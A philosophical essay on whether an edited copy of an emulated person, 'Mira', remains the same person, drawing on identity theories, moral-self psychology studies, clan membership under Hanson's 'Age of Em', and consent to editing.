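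Walker uses the distinction to argue that giving up one's token can be rational. In his example, a person will have a massive stroke within twelve hours, and aliens offer to make a healthy replica on condition that only one of the two bodies survives. He reports that most people he asked would choose the replica, much as they would prefer a complete copy of a lost Shakespeare play to a manuscript with two pages missing. An authority that wanted to delete Mira's running copies and start safer ones might appeal to this case. But the stroke in his example is certain and hours away, while each copy of Mira faces a 1% chance of being attacked each year. Walker also suggests that many people would refuse to give up their token just to avoid three weeks in a spacecraft.

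A deeper objection to relying on types is that, as Parfit points out, a type is an abstract thing, like a number. It cannot love anyone, and it would survive the destruction of the universe. If Mira were her type, no attack could harm her and she would need no protection. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that a person can be uploaded only if a mind is an abstract object of this sort, and that the leading theories of identity assume it is not. A defender of types has to say that the tokens, not the type, feel pain and have plans, but then the tokens seem to be the people who matter.

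Michael Cerullo designed his theory of *branching identity* for uploading. He drops the rule that a person can continue in only one place, and holds that her consciousness continues in every successor who contains at least half of her psychological structure. Mira therefore continues in every variant that keeps 80% of that structure, and in the edited running copy. Repeated edits are harder for the theory to handle. In the ten-day example, each day's Mira continues the previous day's, but the last has only 35% of the first's structure. Cerullo confines his simplest definition to successors activated at the same moment as the original, which leaves this case open. His theory also has to give up the ordinary logic of identity, since copies A and B both continue Mira but are not the same person as each other. It is then unclear how much the theory adds to Parfit's account beyond a different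 name for the relation.

### Nozick and the unaltered copy

Robert Nozick kept the rule that there is at most one Mira. In his view, a later person is Mira if she is Mira's *closest continuer*, meaning that she continues Mira's life closely enough, and more closely than any rival does. If two rivals tie for closest, neither is Mira.

Suppose that engineers pause a running copy and edit her so that she keeps 90% of her links. If nobody starts the file from before the edit, the edited woman has no rival and is the person they paused. If they also start that file, the unaltered woman keeps 100% of the links, so she is the closest continuer and the edited woman is someone else, unless staying on the same hardware counts for a great deal. Yet the edited woman's mind, hardware and memories are the same in both cases. Among Mira's million copies, the 100,000 members of each variant start out exactly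 alike, so they all tie and none is the woman in the saved state. If the authority left one unaltered copy running, that copy would be Mira, but if it left two, no copy would be Mira.

Williams thought that identity could not work like this, because whether a future person is me must depend only on the relation between the two of us, and never on a trivial fact. Parfit illustrates the difficulty with a case in which surgeons transplant half of his brain into one brother's body, while someone in another wing of the hospital drops the other half on a concrete floor. If that half had not fallen, both transplants would have succeeded, and the man in the first body would not have been Parfit. It is strange that an event in another wing could make that difference.

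But Parfit's own psychological criterion also makes identity depend on whether other copies exist, because it has a clause against duplicates. He argues that no plausible criterion can meet both of Williams's requirements, and he regards Nozick's view as a version of his own. So this dependence does not refute Nozick in particular. It arises because continuity can hold between one person and several successors, but at most one of them can be the same person as the original. The same problem arises for institutions. When the French Socialist Party split in 1881, one could know everything that happened without knowing which of the new parties, if either, was the old one. A comparative rule like Nozick's may even be the sensible way to award something that only one successor can hold, such as an office.

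On Nozick's view, whether an edited copy is the same person can depend on whether an unaltered copy also exists. Identity in this sense should not determine how much a copy's survival matters. If it did, the authority could make an edited woman matter more by deleting the unaltered copy, and matter less by restarting it, without touching her. No one should accept that her own survival could gain or lose importance in this way. We can perhaps use Nozick's view to decide who inherits the name, but the authority cannot use it to decide whom it may delete.

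### The living body and the life story

On the *biological view*, a person is a living organism and lasts as long as that organism does. So no emulated Mira, altered or not, is the woman who was scanned. The view does not directly apply to whether emulated people remain the same people afterwards, because they are not organisms. The nearest substitute for a body would be the hardware and the unbroken running of the program. By that analogy, an edited copy started from a file is a new person, while a running copy remains the same person through any edit, even a drastic one, though a pause might need a separate rule.

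Williams gave the best reason to take the analogy seriously. He imagined a surgeon who will destroy someone's memories and character, make him believe that he is Napoleon and then torture him. The victim would dread all of it, including the torture. Similarly, a technician would hardly reassure a running copy of Mira by telling her that the edit would turn her into someone else before impairing her. Parfit replied that if every psychological link is gone, anyone who fears the pain is assuming a hidden further fact about who will feel it, and that there is no such fact.

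Emulated people might find bodies less important than we do. Walker imagines that an ancient alien device has been replacing everyone's body each night with a perfect duplicate. He thinks hardly anyone who learned this would disown their children on the grounds of having been born that morning. A copy whose host moves her between processors every night would know that she lives this way. Walker grants that the example is not decisive. It is a stronger objection to tying Mira's identity to one machine than to tying it to one unbroken stream of activity.

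Marya Schechtman separates the question of whether two people are the same person from the question of which traits and actions are truly someone's own. On her *narrative view*, which addresses the second question, a trait belongs to a person when it has a place in the story by which they understand their life. They need not tell this story aloud, but they must be able to explain themselves when asked, and their explanation must broadly fit the facts.

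An altered copy could meet this standard. Mira might say that she used to trust every caller, that engineers made her warier after a wave of forgeries, and that she has learned to live with it. Her ability to give a true account of the change matters more than whether she came from an edited file or woke from a pause. A secret edit would fail the standard because the copy would explain her wariness by a half-remembered swindle that never happened, and her story would be false about the very change the authority made. An engineer could also make her feel that the trait had always been hers, so it is especially important here that her story fit the facts. The view is less helpful when a million copies begin with the same true story, since it was never meant to count them.

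### What a decision-maker can settle without choosing a theory

Philosophers are unlikely to agree soon on whether the altered copy is the same person. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked academic philosophers whether a person survives a machine that destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly more than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that she survives, and slightly fewer that she dies. The table shows what each view implies for an edit that keeps about 90% of Mira's links.

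| View | Copy started from an edited file while other copies run | Running copy edited in place, with no duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit | Not identical to the woman in the file, but keeps most of what matters | Same person |
| Lewis | Continues one of many people who shared the file's past | Same person |
| Nozick | Not Mira if a rival is closer or ties | Same person |
| Walker | New token, same type | Same token and type |
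| Cerullo | Mira continues in her, as in the others | Mira continues in her |
| Biological, by analogy | New person | Same person |
| Schechtman | Depends on whether she can account truthfully for the edit | The trait is hers if she can account truthfully for it |

The right-hand column shows near agreement that the altered copy is the same person. The only clear exception could be Parfit's narrow version, which he rejects, and only if the edit were radical and unwanted. An authority that lightly edits a running copy should therefore assume that the woman who wakes is the woman it paused, and that she has every right to complain if the edit impairs her.

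Much of the disagreement in the left-hand column is about words. Everyone can accept that two running copies are separate centres of experience, that both remember the same early life, and that relieving one copy's pain does not relieve the other's. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies might be closer to one another than a human being is to herself decades later, and might share some rights and responsibilities. One can consider that proposal without first deciding whether the copies are the same person.

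For any particular alteration, the authority can establish many facts that matter on most of the views. It can record which memories, aims and attachments the edit removes, compared with a fixed saved state, and what it adds. It can also record how long ago the file was saved, whether anyone will run an unaltered copy, and what the altered woman will know about the change. Parfit thinks someone who knew all such facts would know everything about what happens to Mira. His opponents think there is something more to know, but they have no way to detect it.

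The law may still need a rule for when an altered copy counts as the same person. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, connect identity after uploading with social construction, and a society could recognise an altered copy as Mira for some purposes and not for others. Walker suggests that practical ethics may decide the question when the metaphysical arguments are balanced. He imagines a man who murders an enemy and then steps into a replicating machine. If the law tied identity to the body, the replica would be a new and innocent person. A rule that every edit creates a new person would likewise let any copy escape responsibility for her crimes or debts by being edited. The authority would have an incentive to favour the opposite rule, that no edit ever ends a person, because it could then erase almost all of Mira and still say she had survived.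 These are practical reasons for choosing a rule, and they do not show that Mira would still exist after such an edit.

For the most extreme alterations, the choice of theory matters less than it seems, because the edit fails to protect Mira on either view. If engineers overwrite a running copy of her with another woman's memories and character, the psychological views imply that Mira has ceased to exist. On the analogy with the body, she still exists but has lost everything she cared about.

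The choice of theory matters most when the authority proposes to delete running copies and start altered ones in their place. If Parfit is right and the altered copies are made from a recent save, each copy loses little more than a few hours of memory. If a person is tied to one unbroken stream of activity, each deletion kills someone, and replacing a million copies would kill a million people. Editing the copies in place is the more cautious choice, and if the caution proves unnecessary, the authority has lost only some convenience.

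## What people judge about changed minds

An edited Mira would live among people who knew her before, such as her brother and employer, and they would decide for themselves whether she is still Mira. Psychologists have studied what such judgements depend on, but all their participants were biological humans judging other biological humans, so the results apply to emulated people only by analogy.

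### Moral character counts for more than memory

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, ran five online experiments with Americans. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who has part of his brain replaced after a car crash. Each participant read one of five endings and rated the claim that the patient is still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when Jim's mind was unchanged and 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, a difference that could easily be chance. It was 3.7 both when he had lost all memory of his earlier life and when he had lost all his desires. The only average on the "not Jim" side of the scale was 4.8, when he had lost his conscience.

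In another experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently remove one trait, and rated how much each pill would change the person taking it, from 0% (the same person) to 100% (completely different). In a third, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated how much each of 56 changes would alter his true self.

| Kind of trait | Average change if a pill removes it | Average change if it differs in an old friend |
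|---|---|---|
| Morality | 61% | 62% |
| Personality | 52% | 45% |
| Desires and preferences | 40% | 31% |
| Memory | 39% | 36% |
| Perception | 38% | 30% |
| Basic cognition, such as attention | – | 38% |

Scores varied widely around the average within each kind. Losing one's memories of commuting scored 22%, but losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53%. Losing the ability to recognise celebrities scored 19%, and losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69%, although both are the same sort of deficit. Strohminger and Nichols infer that memories matter to identity mainly through their connection with other people. Deleting Mira's memory of her quarrel with her brother would therefore probably seem a bigger change than deleting her memories of a year of train journeys.

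One of the experiments included caution, a trait that a security edit might well strengthen. The researchers asked 118 people to imagine that someone had been reincarnated with their true self intact, and to pick which of two traits was more likely to have survived. Participants picked each of the ten moral traits more often than any of the ten others. They chose honesty in 89% of its comparisons and caution in only 28%, so people might see a more cautious Mira as much the same woman.

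Strohminger and Nichols suggest that we keep track of individuals largely to know whom to cooperate with, and that moral traits are the best guide to this. They add that losing memories may matter more to the person who loses them than to their friends. If so, the ranking reflects what other people need from Mira, and she might rank the same losses differently.

### Relatives of people with brain disease

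In a later paper, *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) asked about real patients instead of imaginary ones. They recruited 248 volunteers through online support groups, most of them spouses who saw the patient every day. Seventy-six described a patient with frontotemporal dementia, which often damages empathy and social restraint, 114 a patient with Alzheimer's disease, and 58 a patient with ALS, which mainly affects movement and served as the comparison. On a five-point scale, relatives' sense that the patient was "still the same person underneath" averaged 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases impaired daily life about equally, so overall severity does not explain the difference.

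The researchers then estimated how strongly each symptom predicted a loss of identity, holding the others constant. Moral change had a coefficient of 0.73, which means that relatives who reported one standard deviation more of it reported about three-quarters of a standard deviation more identity change. Loss of language had a coefficient of 0.15. Memory loss, depression and movement problems had no measurable effect, and neither did changes in non-moral personality, which had come second in the imaginary cases.

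Finding no measurable effect of memory loss does not rule one out. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, memory loss had a coefficient of 0.28, about half that of moral change, but the group was too small to distinguish this from zero. Each relative also supplied both ratings, and a wife who feels that she has lost her husband may judge his character more harshly. In the model that Strohminger and Nichols prefer, moral change damages a relationship because it makes the patient seem like someone else. They found weaker links when they put the damage to the relationship before the change in perceived identity, but they surveyed relatives only once, so they cannot establish which came first.

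Deep brain stimulation is a closer parallel to a deliberate edit. Surgeons implant electrodes that send current into the brain, most often to treat Parkinson's disease, and many ethicists have written that this can change a patient's personality. In 2018, Frederic Gilbert and two colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found few first-hand studies behind the claim. They called the debate a speculative bubble, but they took the possibility seriously and called for better ways to measure such changes. Jonathan Pugh and colleagues replied that the trials Gilbert's team wanted might not show whether the stimulation itself causes the changes, and that it matters more whether the changes are morally important, whatever their cause. In Mira's case, engineers could separate the causes more easily by comparing an edited copy with an unedited one from the same saved state, if starting both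 were acceptable.

### Change for the worse and change for the better

Phineas Gage was a nineteenth-century railway worker whose friends said he was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod went through his head. People usually take the story to show that a large enough change seems to end a person. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, tested whether the direction of the change matters too. Of 140 participants, some read about a kind Phineas who became cruel and the rest about a cruel Phineas who became kind. On a scale from 1 (the same person) to 7 (a different person), participants gave an average rating of 3.26 for the change to cruelty and 2.61 for the change to kindness.

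He found a similar gap when he tested another 140 people with a story of Parfit's, in which a young Russian socialist makes his wife promise to give away his land even if he later asks her not to. The average rating was 3.63 when the man lost his socialist ideals and 2.85 in a reversed version in which he acquired them. All four averages are on the "same person" side of the scale, so participants tended to think the person had survived even when the change was for the worse.

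Tobia sees two ways to interpret this. If the direction of a change has no bearing on identity, our reactions to such stories are poor evidence about identity. If it does, identity is partly a matter of value judgements. Either way, an authority that regards its edit as an improvement will find it easy to believe that Mira has survived, while a brother who finds her colder may not. In *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, Tobia warns that people making decisions about cognitive enhancement should be particularly careful about this effect.

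Even improving a copy's morals could lead people to doubt that it is the same person. The project summary *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that moral change in either direction disrupts judgements of identity more than memory loss does. The effect shrinks or disappears among people who score high on a measure of psychopathy.

### Whether the studies measure identity at all

Starmans and Bloom (2018) object in *Nothing Personal* that many of these experiments fail to separate similarity from identity. A participant who denies that the patient is "still Jim" may mean only that Jim has changed a lot.

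Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues tested the objection in *One—But Not the Same* by asking participants how many people each story described. They repeated Tobia's experiment and again found that people were more willing to call Phineas a different person when he became cruel than when he became kind. But when the same participants were asked to count the people in the story, leaving out the doctors and two commentators, 92% answered "one" for the change to cruelty and 93% for the change to kindness. The researchers also repeated the story of Jim's transplant. Participants were less willing to call him "still Jim" when he had no conscience, yet 93% of those who read that version counted one person, compared with 86% of those who read that his mind was unchanged, a difference that could be due to chance.

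In a reply to Starmans and Bloom, De Freitas and colleagues (2018) argued that the simplest explanation of the findings is that people think moral goodness defines a person, so someone who loses it is gone. The counting results make this hard to believe if "gone" is meant literally. But counting is not a perfect test, because each story follows a single body and readers may have counted bodies. Urminsky and Bartels defend the research more modestly, by treating identity as something that exists in people's judgements. They point out that someone can say she lost her grandmother long ago and that she visited her today, without feeling any contradiction.

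The objection succeeds against the claim that most people think a moral change literally replaces one person with another. But the findings are no less useful to the authority, because the granddaughter has still lost something.

### One person in two places

In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri tested whether other people share most philosophers' assumption that nobody can be in two places at once. They ran six experiments with between 100 and 154 Americans each. In one, Derek steps into a teletransporter on Earth, and one figure steps out on Venus and another on Mars. Seventy per cent of participants said that Derek hugged both his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars, although only 56% ticked both planets when asked where he was. When surgeons put the two halves of Derek's brain into two new bodies, 73% said that he hugged both women. Most people still gave this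 kind of answer when the two figures spent a week apart, or when one gained five pounds and the other lost five.

De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, doubt that people really think of one person as two. They asked participants to imagine that scientists had copied them, and to say who "is you". When the original was alive and the story was told from the outside, 87% chose the original and 13% chose both. When the original, Derek, vanished and two equal copies appeared, 62% said both were Derek, and 57% said both could get into bed with his wife. But when participants imagined being in two houses at once, only 26% reported experiencing two consciousnesses. Most of the others pictured a split screen or switched back and forth between the scenes.

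These results suggest that what happens to the unaltered copies will affect how people see the variants. If one unaltered Mira keeps running, people may well regard her as the real one. If the authority alters every copy, people may be more willing to accept all ten variants as Mira, even though the variants' minds would be the same in both cases. But neither team tested copies with different characters, and a ten-pound difference in body weight is a poor substitute for a difference in character.

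The way the procedure is described also affects people's judgments. Across De Freitas and Rips's versions of the copying story, 6% of participants identified with the copy alone when they read about it from the outside, and 33% did when they read what it felt like to wake up as the copy. An authority could make an edit sound more like survival just by describing it to Mira from the altered copy's point of view.

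### Choosing an alteration that others will accept

Several edits might protect Mira against the forged call from her brother. Sharpening her hearing changes only her perception, so it is the least likely to make people say she is no longer herself. Making her calmer is riskier, since removing anxiety scored 54% in the pill experiment, well above the average for memory. Making her care less about her brother would probably be the worst choice, because it affects her loyalty and compassion. If two edits protect her equally well, the authority has a reason to choose the one that spares her moral character, even if it changes her perception or some of her memories.

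The authority would need to check this by watching how Mira behaves. An edit to her hearing could make every voice sound slightly false, and she might become less generous as a result. An edit also isn't harmless just because other people accept the result. Participants accepted Jim more readily without his memories than without his conscience, but that doesn't mean the authority may erase Mira's past.

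### What biological humans cannot settle

People already disagree about whether an emulation would be the person who was scanned. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 22 people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival. Sixteen of them (73%) at least leaned towards the view that emulation would be genuine revival, and five (23%) leaned against it or rejected it. The sample is tiny, fewer than half of those invited replied, and people in this field have an unusual interest in the answer. The paper also cites a survey of cryonicists, about half of whom thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. Philosophers are no closer to agreement than in the 2009 survey. In one published in 2023, 40% considered teletransportation death and 35% considered it survival. None of these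 surveys covered an emulation that someone had altered.

Even if nearly everyone judged that Mira survives an edit, that would not show that she does. People's judgments vary with the direction of the change and the wording of the story, and neither obviously affects whether she still exists.

Emulated people might also judge differently. Someone who meets her own copies every day may care less about sharing a past and more about small differences in character, or she may stop finding such differences disturbing. Their testimony would also be hard to interpret. As one of McKenzie's respondents observed, a faithful emulation of someone who was enthusiastic about emulation would still be enthusiastic. If only enthusiasts volunteer for scanning, nearly every emulated person will say that she survived it, whether or not she did.

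## Whether an altered copy still belongs to its clan

Mira's brother can decide only how he will treat an altered copy of her. The other copies may have more power over the altered one, because a clan could hold its members' savings, reputation and political influence in common. Every altered copy belongs to the clan in the sense that she descends from the original Mira, but she may or may not keep the rights and duties of membership.

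Whether an altered copy belongs to its clan is a separate question from whether it is still the same person. Two unaltered copies are separate people, but both belong. If an engineer sharpens a running copy's hearing, she is the same woman on almost every theory of identity, but the other copies could still expel her the next day. A copy started from a heavily edited file may be somebody new, and the clan may still welcome her as a family welcomes an adopted child. An authority that proves Mira survived the edit has therefore not shown that she keeps her membership, or the pension that depends on it.

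### What a clan would be for

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects emulated people to trust their clans more than we trust our families, or even an identical twin. Clans would therefore handle money, pay for harm that members cause, negotiate over wages and act as political blocs. Most wages would go to about a thousand highly productive clans, each known by a single name such as "John". Their members would know one another well and discriminate against rarer clans.

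Shulman explains where such trust could come from. Copies of one saved state start with the same motives and loyalties, so testers could learn what these are by putting some copies through staged situations and observing their software directly. The clan could then start any number of copies with those motives. Experience might later change their values, so the copies would agree in advance to be deleted after a limited time. Shulman calls the result a *superorganism*, a group of related emulations who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Its members could keep agreements with one another even where no court could enforce them.

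A clan as Hanson describes it could probably tolerate an odd member, as families do, but a superorganism could not tolerate one whose motives differed. Its members rely on having tested their motives and found them identical.

Neither forecast accounts for mandated diversification. In a talk about his book, Hanson assumes that people can start, stop, copy, erase, speed up or slow down an emulation but don't know how to edit one, though the book allows a limited set of tweaks. The copies in his clans therefore differ mainly in their experiences, and they might stop trusting each other if an authority deliberately made them different. Hanson leaves open whether copies' sense of shared identity would fade gradually or in steps as they became more different.

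### Four tests of membership

Suppose the authority has made three of the edits considered earlier, each in a different variant. One variant has sharper hearing, one is calmer under pressure, and one cares less about Mira's brother. A clan could decide whether they still belong based on their descent, how similar they are to other members, whether those members recognize them, or whether an official register lists them.

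Descent is the easiest test to apply, if someone keeps reliable records of who was copied from whom. All three variants pass it. But a copy would also pass if engineers had replaced all her memories and her whole character with another woman's, and a copy blended from two people's files would have a claim to belong to two clans.

A clan that exists for trust has more reason to ask whether a copy still shares the others' goals. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) relies on a similar test for AI agents, which are also hard to tell apart and easy to copy. It proposes a legal entity, the *A-corp*, that humans own and AIs run. An A-corp can hold property, make contracts and be sued. AIs need resources to pursue their goals, so those in control of an A-corp have a strong incentive to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Over time, each A-corp should develop a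 stable membership and coherent goals, without anyone having to define who belongs.

If Mira's clan decided membership by shared goals, the variant with sharper hearing would stay. The calmer one probably would too, unless anxiety had been her reason for keeping the clan's rules. The third variant no longer shares one of the clan's goals if the copies save money partly to look after their brother, but her feelings about him may not matter if they only sell programming. Someone unrelated to Mira could also qualify by sharing all the clan's goals.

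A similarity test also needs something to compare copies with. Once the authority has altered every copy, no unaltered Mira is running, though the clan could use the original saved state. But with a threshold of 70%, the earlier pair of variants would both count as similar to Mira and not to each other, because each kept 80% of the original links and they shared 64%.

The case for recognition draws on Bamford and Danaher, who argue that personal identity is largely a product of social practice. They contrast a wristwatch, which would still be a wristwatch if the society that made it collapsed, with a prime minister, who holds office only while people accept the procedure that put her there. On their account, a person's roles, rights and duties are mostly like the prime minister's office, and clan membership would be too.

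Their main example is the Dalai Lama. After one dies, Tibetan Buddhists look for a child who can identify the dead man's possessions and the people close to him. His disciples then raise the child in the role, and the child learns to behave as they expect. Bamford and Danaher also point to people with severe amnesia, who can often resume their old identity if friends and family help them, but otherwise have to build a new one. An altered Mira might likewise remain one of the clan because the others kept calling her and relying on her, though she might become a stranger to them if they shunned her.

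Recognition also depends on how fast someone changes. Bamford and Danaher observe that we accept new interests and attitudes in a friend we haven't seen for ten years, but would be alarmed if the same changes happened overnight. Phasing in an edit might help a variant keep her place in the clan, though she would lose just as much of herself. Judging by the experiments on biological humans, the copies would be most likely to reject the variant who cares less about her brother. Bamford and Danaher say they are describing how identity works, not defending it, so their account does not show that the copies would be right to reject her.

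A register of members would let banks and courts quickly check whether an altered copy belongs to its clan. Arbel and colleagues want every act of an A-corp to carry a secure digital certificate, and a clan could issue certificates to its members in the same way. But who appears on the register would depend on the membership rule its keeper had chosen. One keeper might remove every edited copy, while another might list everyone descended from the original scan.

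| Test | Sharper hearing | Calmer under pressure | Cares less about her brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent | Belongs | Belongs | Belongs |
| Similar motives | Belongs | Probably belongs | Depends on the clan's aims |
| Recognition | Probably belongs | Probably belongs, especially if the change is gradual | Doubtful |
| Registration | Depends on the register's rule | Depends on the register's rule | Depends on the register's rule |

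The tests suit different purposes. Descent is the best basis for rights such as a share of savings, because neither an edit nor a majority vote can take it away from a copy. Similar motives are a better guide to who should control the money.

### What a copy could lose

The Slate Star Codex review of Hanson's book describes a way for poor copies to afford retirement. Thousands of them pool their savings, and when they reach retirement, all but one, chosen at random, disappear. If 1,000 Miras each contribute $100, the survivor retires on $100,000. If the clan expels a copy the day before the draw, she loses a one-in-a-thousand chance of that sum, which is worth $100 on average. But the clan might have good reason to exclude a copy whose edit has made her unwilling to disappear, since she could collect the money if she won and refuse to go if she lost. Returning her $100 before the draw would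 be fair to both sides.

An expelled copy's skills would be harder to divide. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies might share rights in intellectual property, and that a set of copies might earn its living mainly from its members' valuable skills. They also think the law may have to restrict any one copy's freedom to sell those skills, or nobody would have enough incentive to pay for training. A surgeon, for example, would still know how to operate after the clan expelled her. She would lose her livelihood if the clan could forbid her to use that knowledge, but the clan might lose its income if she could sell copies of herself to anyone. A reasonable compromise would let her work as a surgeon but not let her license others to copy her.

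An altered Mira could also lose her reputation. On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that people might prefer to deal with the few hundred types they have come to know over a lifetime, and treat everyone else as strangers. An employer who has hired Miras for years knows what to expect from them. The clan could reply that those expectations may be wrong for an altered Mira, and that her mistakes would damage the others' reputations. Publishing each copy's variant would meet that objection without expelling anyone.

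An altered copy would learn less from her siblings' records even if the clan kept her. In his post *Help Me Imagine*, Hanson asks readers to imagine a close community of workers copied a hundred times. A woman in one community could find out how many of her copies were still with the same husband, and what those couples fought about. If the communities grew too different, the records would be less useful to her. Each of Mira's variants would start with no record of life after its own edit, though its 100,000 members would soon build one. The authority cannot fully prevent this loss, because diversification is partly meant to make copies less predictable from one another.

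Political influence and legal protection might also depend on the clan. Hanson thinks one vote per copy would work badly, and he expects coalitions of clans to dominate politics. A copy outside any clan might then have nobody to represent her. In *Rules*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, he suggests that if someone has erased a copy, a court could ask very close copies what she would have wanted. If an attack destroyed every copy of a variant, the closest surviving copies would belong to other variants. If their clan had expelled the destroyed variant, they might have no standing to speak for its members.

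### Whether the authority must guarantee membership

The altered copies did not choose to become different. The authority changed them to make the clan safer, and if they then lost their savings and standing, they would bear that loss for everyone's security. (Compensation for copies injured by the procedure is a separate question.) An authority that had to guarantee membership would also have a reason to choose edits the other copies could accept, such as sharper hearing instead of weaker affection. A clan that stays together is also safer, because if an attack disabled one variant, the other nine would be the people most likely to restart its saved states and keep its promises.

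However, an authority that can order a clan to pay a pension still cannot make its members trust someone. A clan is useful mostly because its members trust each other, and forcing them to share their secrets with a woman whose loyalties an outsider has rewritten could destroy that trust. An authority could also abuse a full guarantee. If it edited the values of six variants and guaranteed their votes, it would control 600,000 of the clan's million votes, and with them the clan's money.

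These objections count only against guaranteeing everything. The authority could still guarantee each copy's share of the savings, her freedom to work, and her cover against claims for harm, since none of these requires the others to trust her. The clan could still decide who learns its secrets or acts in its name. Arbel and colleagues describe a way to do this in A-corps, where the AI manager can grant subordinates narrow permissions instead of full control. Voting is the difficult case, because a copy without a vote cannot defend her other rights. She should normally keep her vote, but then the authority should have no power to edit values, because it could use that power to choose how she votes.

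### Whether the clan may expel members it no longer trusts

If clan members are liable for one another's debts and crimes, they have a stake in who belongs. Freedom of association also seems to include the freedom to end an association. Expulsion is mild compared with the practice of a superorganism, which deletes its members before their values can drift.

But a clan that expelled an entire variant would be punishing 100,000 women for something an engineer had done to them, however they had behaved. Voting would not protect them, because any one variant is outnumbered nine to one. If the copies repeatedly voted out the variant they trusted least, eight votes would shrink the clan from a million to 200,000, and the last two variants would be deadlocked. A clan could also escape responsibility for an injury by expelling the copy who caused it. Bostrom and Shulman compare the shared responsibility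 of related copies to the way the law holds a person responsible for what she did when she was younger. Expelling a copy should therefore not cancel claims that arose while she was a member.

Political philosophers have argued about similar questions in religious and cultural groups, though this is only an analogy because the members of those groups are unedited biological humans. Chandran Kukathas argued in 1992 that a liberal state should largely avoid interfering in such groups if their members are free to leave. Susan Moller Okin replied in 2002 that this freedom is worth little to people, often girls and women, whose upbringing has left them without the education or money to live elsewhere.

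Losing membership in a group can mean losing property. A Hutterite colony, a religious community that owns everything in common, expelled members who had joined another church. They asked for a share of the assets they had worked for years to build up, but in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) the Supreme Court of Canada decided that they were entitled to nothing. One judge dissented, arguing that a church may not make rules that deprive its members of the freedom to change their religion. The expelled Miras would have a better claim than the Hutterites, because the Hutterites had changed their beliefs themselves.

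Courts may also be reluctant to decide who belongs. Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico, married a man from outside it. The Pueblo admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. Her children grew up there and spoke its language, but they could not vote in Pueblo elections or inherit her home. They passed the tests of descent and similarity and failed only the test of registration. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear her challenge, largely out of respect for the tribe's right to govern itself. The decision carries less weight for Mira's clan, because the clan is not a people with a history of self-government that outsiders tried to suppress.

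The legal historian Mark Weiner argues in a Cato Unbound essay that individual liberty needs a state strong enough to break the power of clans. The Cato Institute's introduction to the debate contrasts societies where a person's rights depend on her place in a kinship group with societies where people are born legally equal and take on most obligations by choice. Hanson notes in *Beware Extended Family* that people in most farming societies trusted their clans and felt little duty to treat outsiders fairly. If emulated people depended on their clans in this way, expulsion could be ruinous. It would do much less harm if the state gave every copy legal protection and her own vote, and the state could then leave clans freer to choose their members.

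A clan should therefore be able to withdraw its trust from a copy more easily than take away her property. It could restrict her access to money and secrets as soon as it had evidence about her motives. To expel her, it should have to show a court it does not control what she herself has done or is likely to do, and pay out her share. The size of the group also matters, because a variant with 100,000 copies could set up a clan of its own, with its own savings and reputation, but a single copy could not.

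An altered copy may also want to leave her clan, and a guarantee of membership should not oblige her to stay. To live elsewhere, she would need hardware to run on, which the clan may own, and some control over her saved states. If the clan kept all of them, it could start another copy of her from a state saved before she wanted to leave.

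## Whose consent counts, and when it must be given

If a clan can vote on who belongs to it, it may claim that it can also vote on altering its members. The authority would welcome this, because it could ask one body for permission instead of asking a million women. Relying on a consent form that the original Mira signed before her scan would be even easier. Either way, a copy might not learn about the edit until after it was made.

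Doctors who treat biological patients generally look for four things in valid consent. The patient needs the *capacity* to understand the choice and reason about it, and *information* about the treatment, its risks and the alternatives. Her agreement has to be *voluntary*, which rules out threats and manipulation, and she has to be free to *withdraw* it.

A healthy copy of Mira has as much capacity to consent as any other adult while she is running, but the other conditions for valid consent are harder to meet. The authority cannot inform her about the effects of an edit that nobody has tested. Whoever owns the hardware can switch her off, so she may be afraid to refuse. Once engineers have edited her, withdrawing her consent stops only the next edit, and she may no longer want to withdraw it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people may fail to foresee the drawbacks of changing their motives,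 and that the new motives may then make them unwilling to reverse the change.

### Who could give consent

One proposal is that the biological original consents for all her copies. IEET's essay on software copies defends this on the grounds that a copy and her original are the same person. It compares copying to plastic surgery, arguing that a woman who may authorise twenty-two operations on her own face may also authorise a second version of her mind. But a surgery patient lives with the result, whereas the original Mira would not feel an edit that impaired her copy, and she may have died decades earlier. She also could not have known, when she signed, which attacks would threaten her copies or what edits engineers would propose.

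Permission to make a copy may not cover what others later do with it. Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025), in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, discuss AI imitations of Holocaust survivors, which are far cruder than emulations. They apply John Danaher and Sven Nyholm's principle that a digital duplicate requires informed consent to its ongoing use as well as its creation. They also ask whether people can revoke such consent, and whether duplication, like slavery, might be something nobody can truly consent to. Under Danaher and Nyholm's principle, Mira's form might permit someone to start a copy, but a later edit would need separate consent.

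Mira at the moment of saving is a better person to ask, because a copy started from that file wakes up remembering that she has just agreed. If Mira, the surgeon, agrees to a small edit one evening and her employer starts edited copies the next morning, her consent is about as close as anyone can get to asking those copies in advance. But if she herself goes on running unaltered, she has accepted a risk that only other people will bear, and her copies may feel that she was too willing to risk their safety.

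Asking the running copy for consent avoids both difficulties. She knows the current danger, will live with the result, and can still change her mind just before the engineers begin. If she can decide, the authority needs either her agreement or an argument for acting without it.

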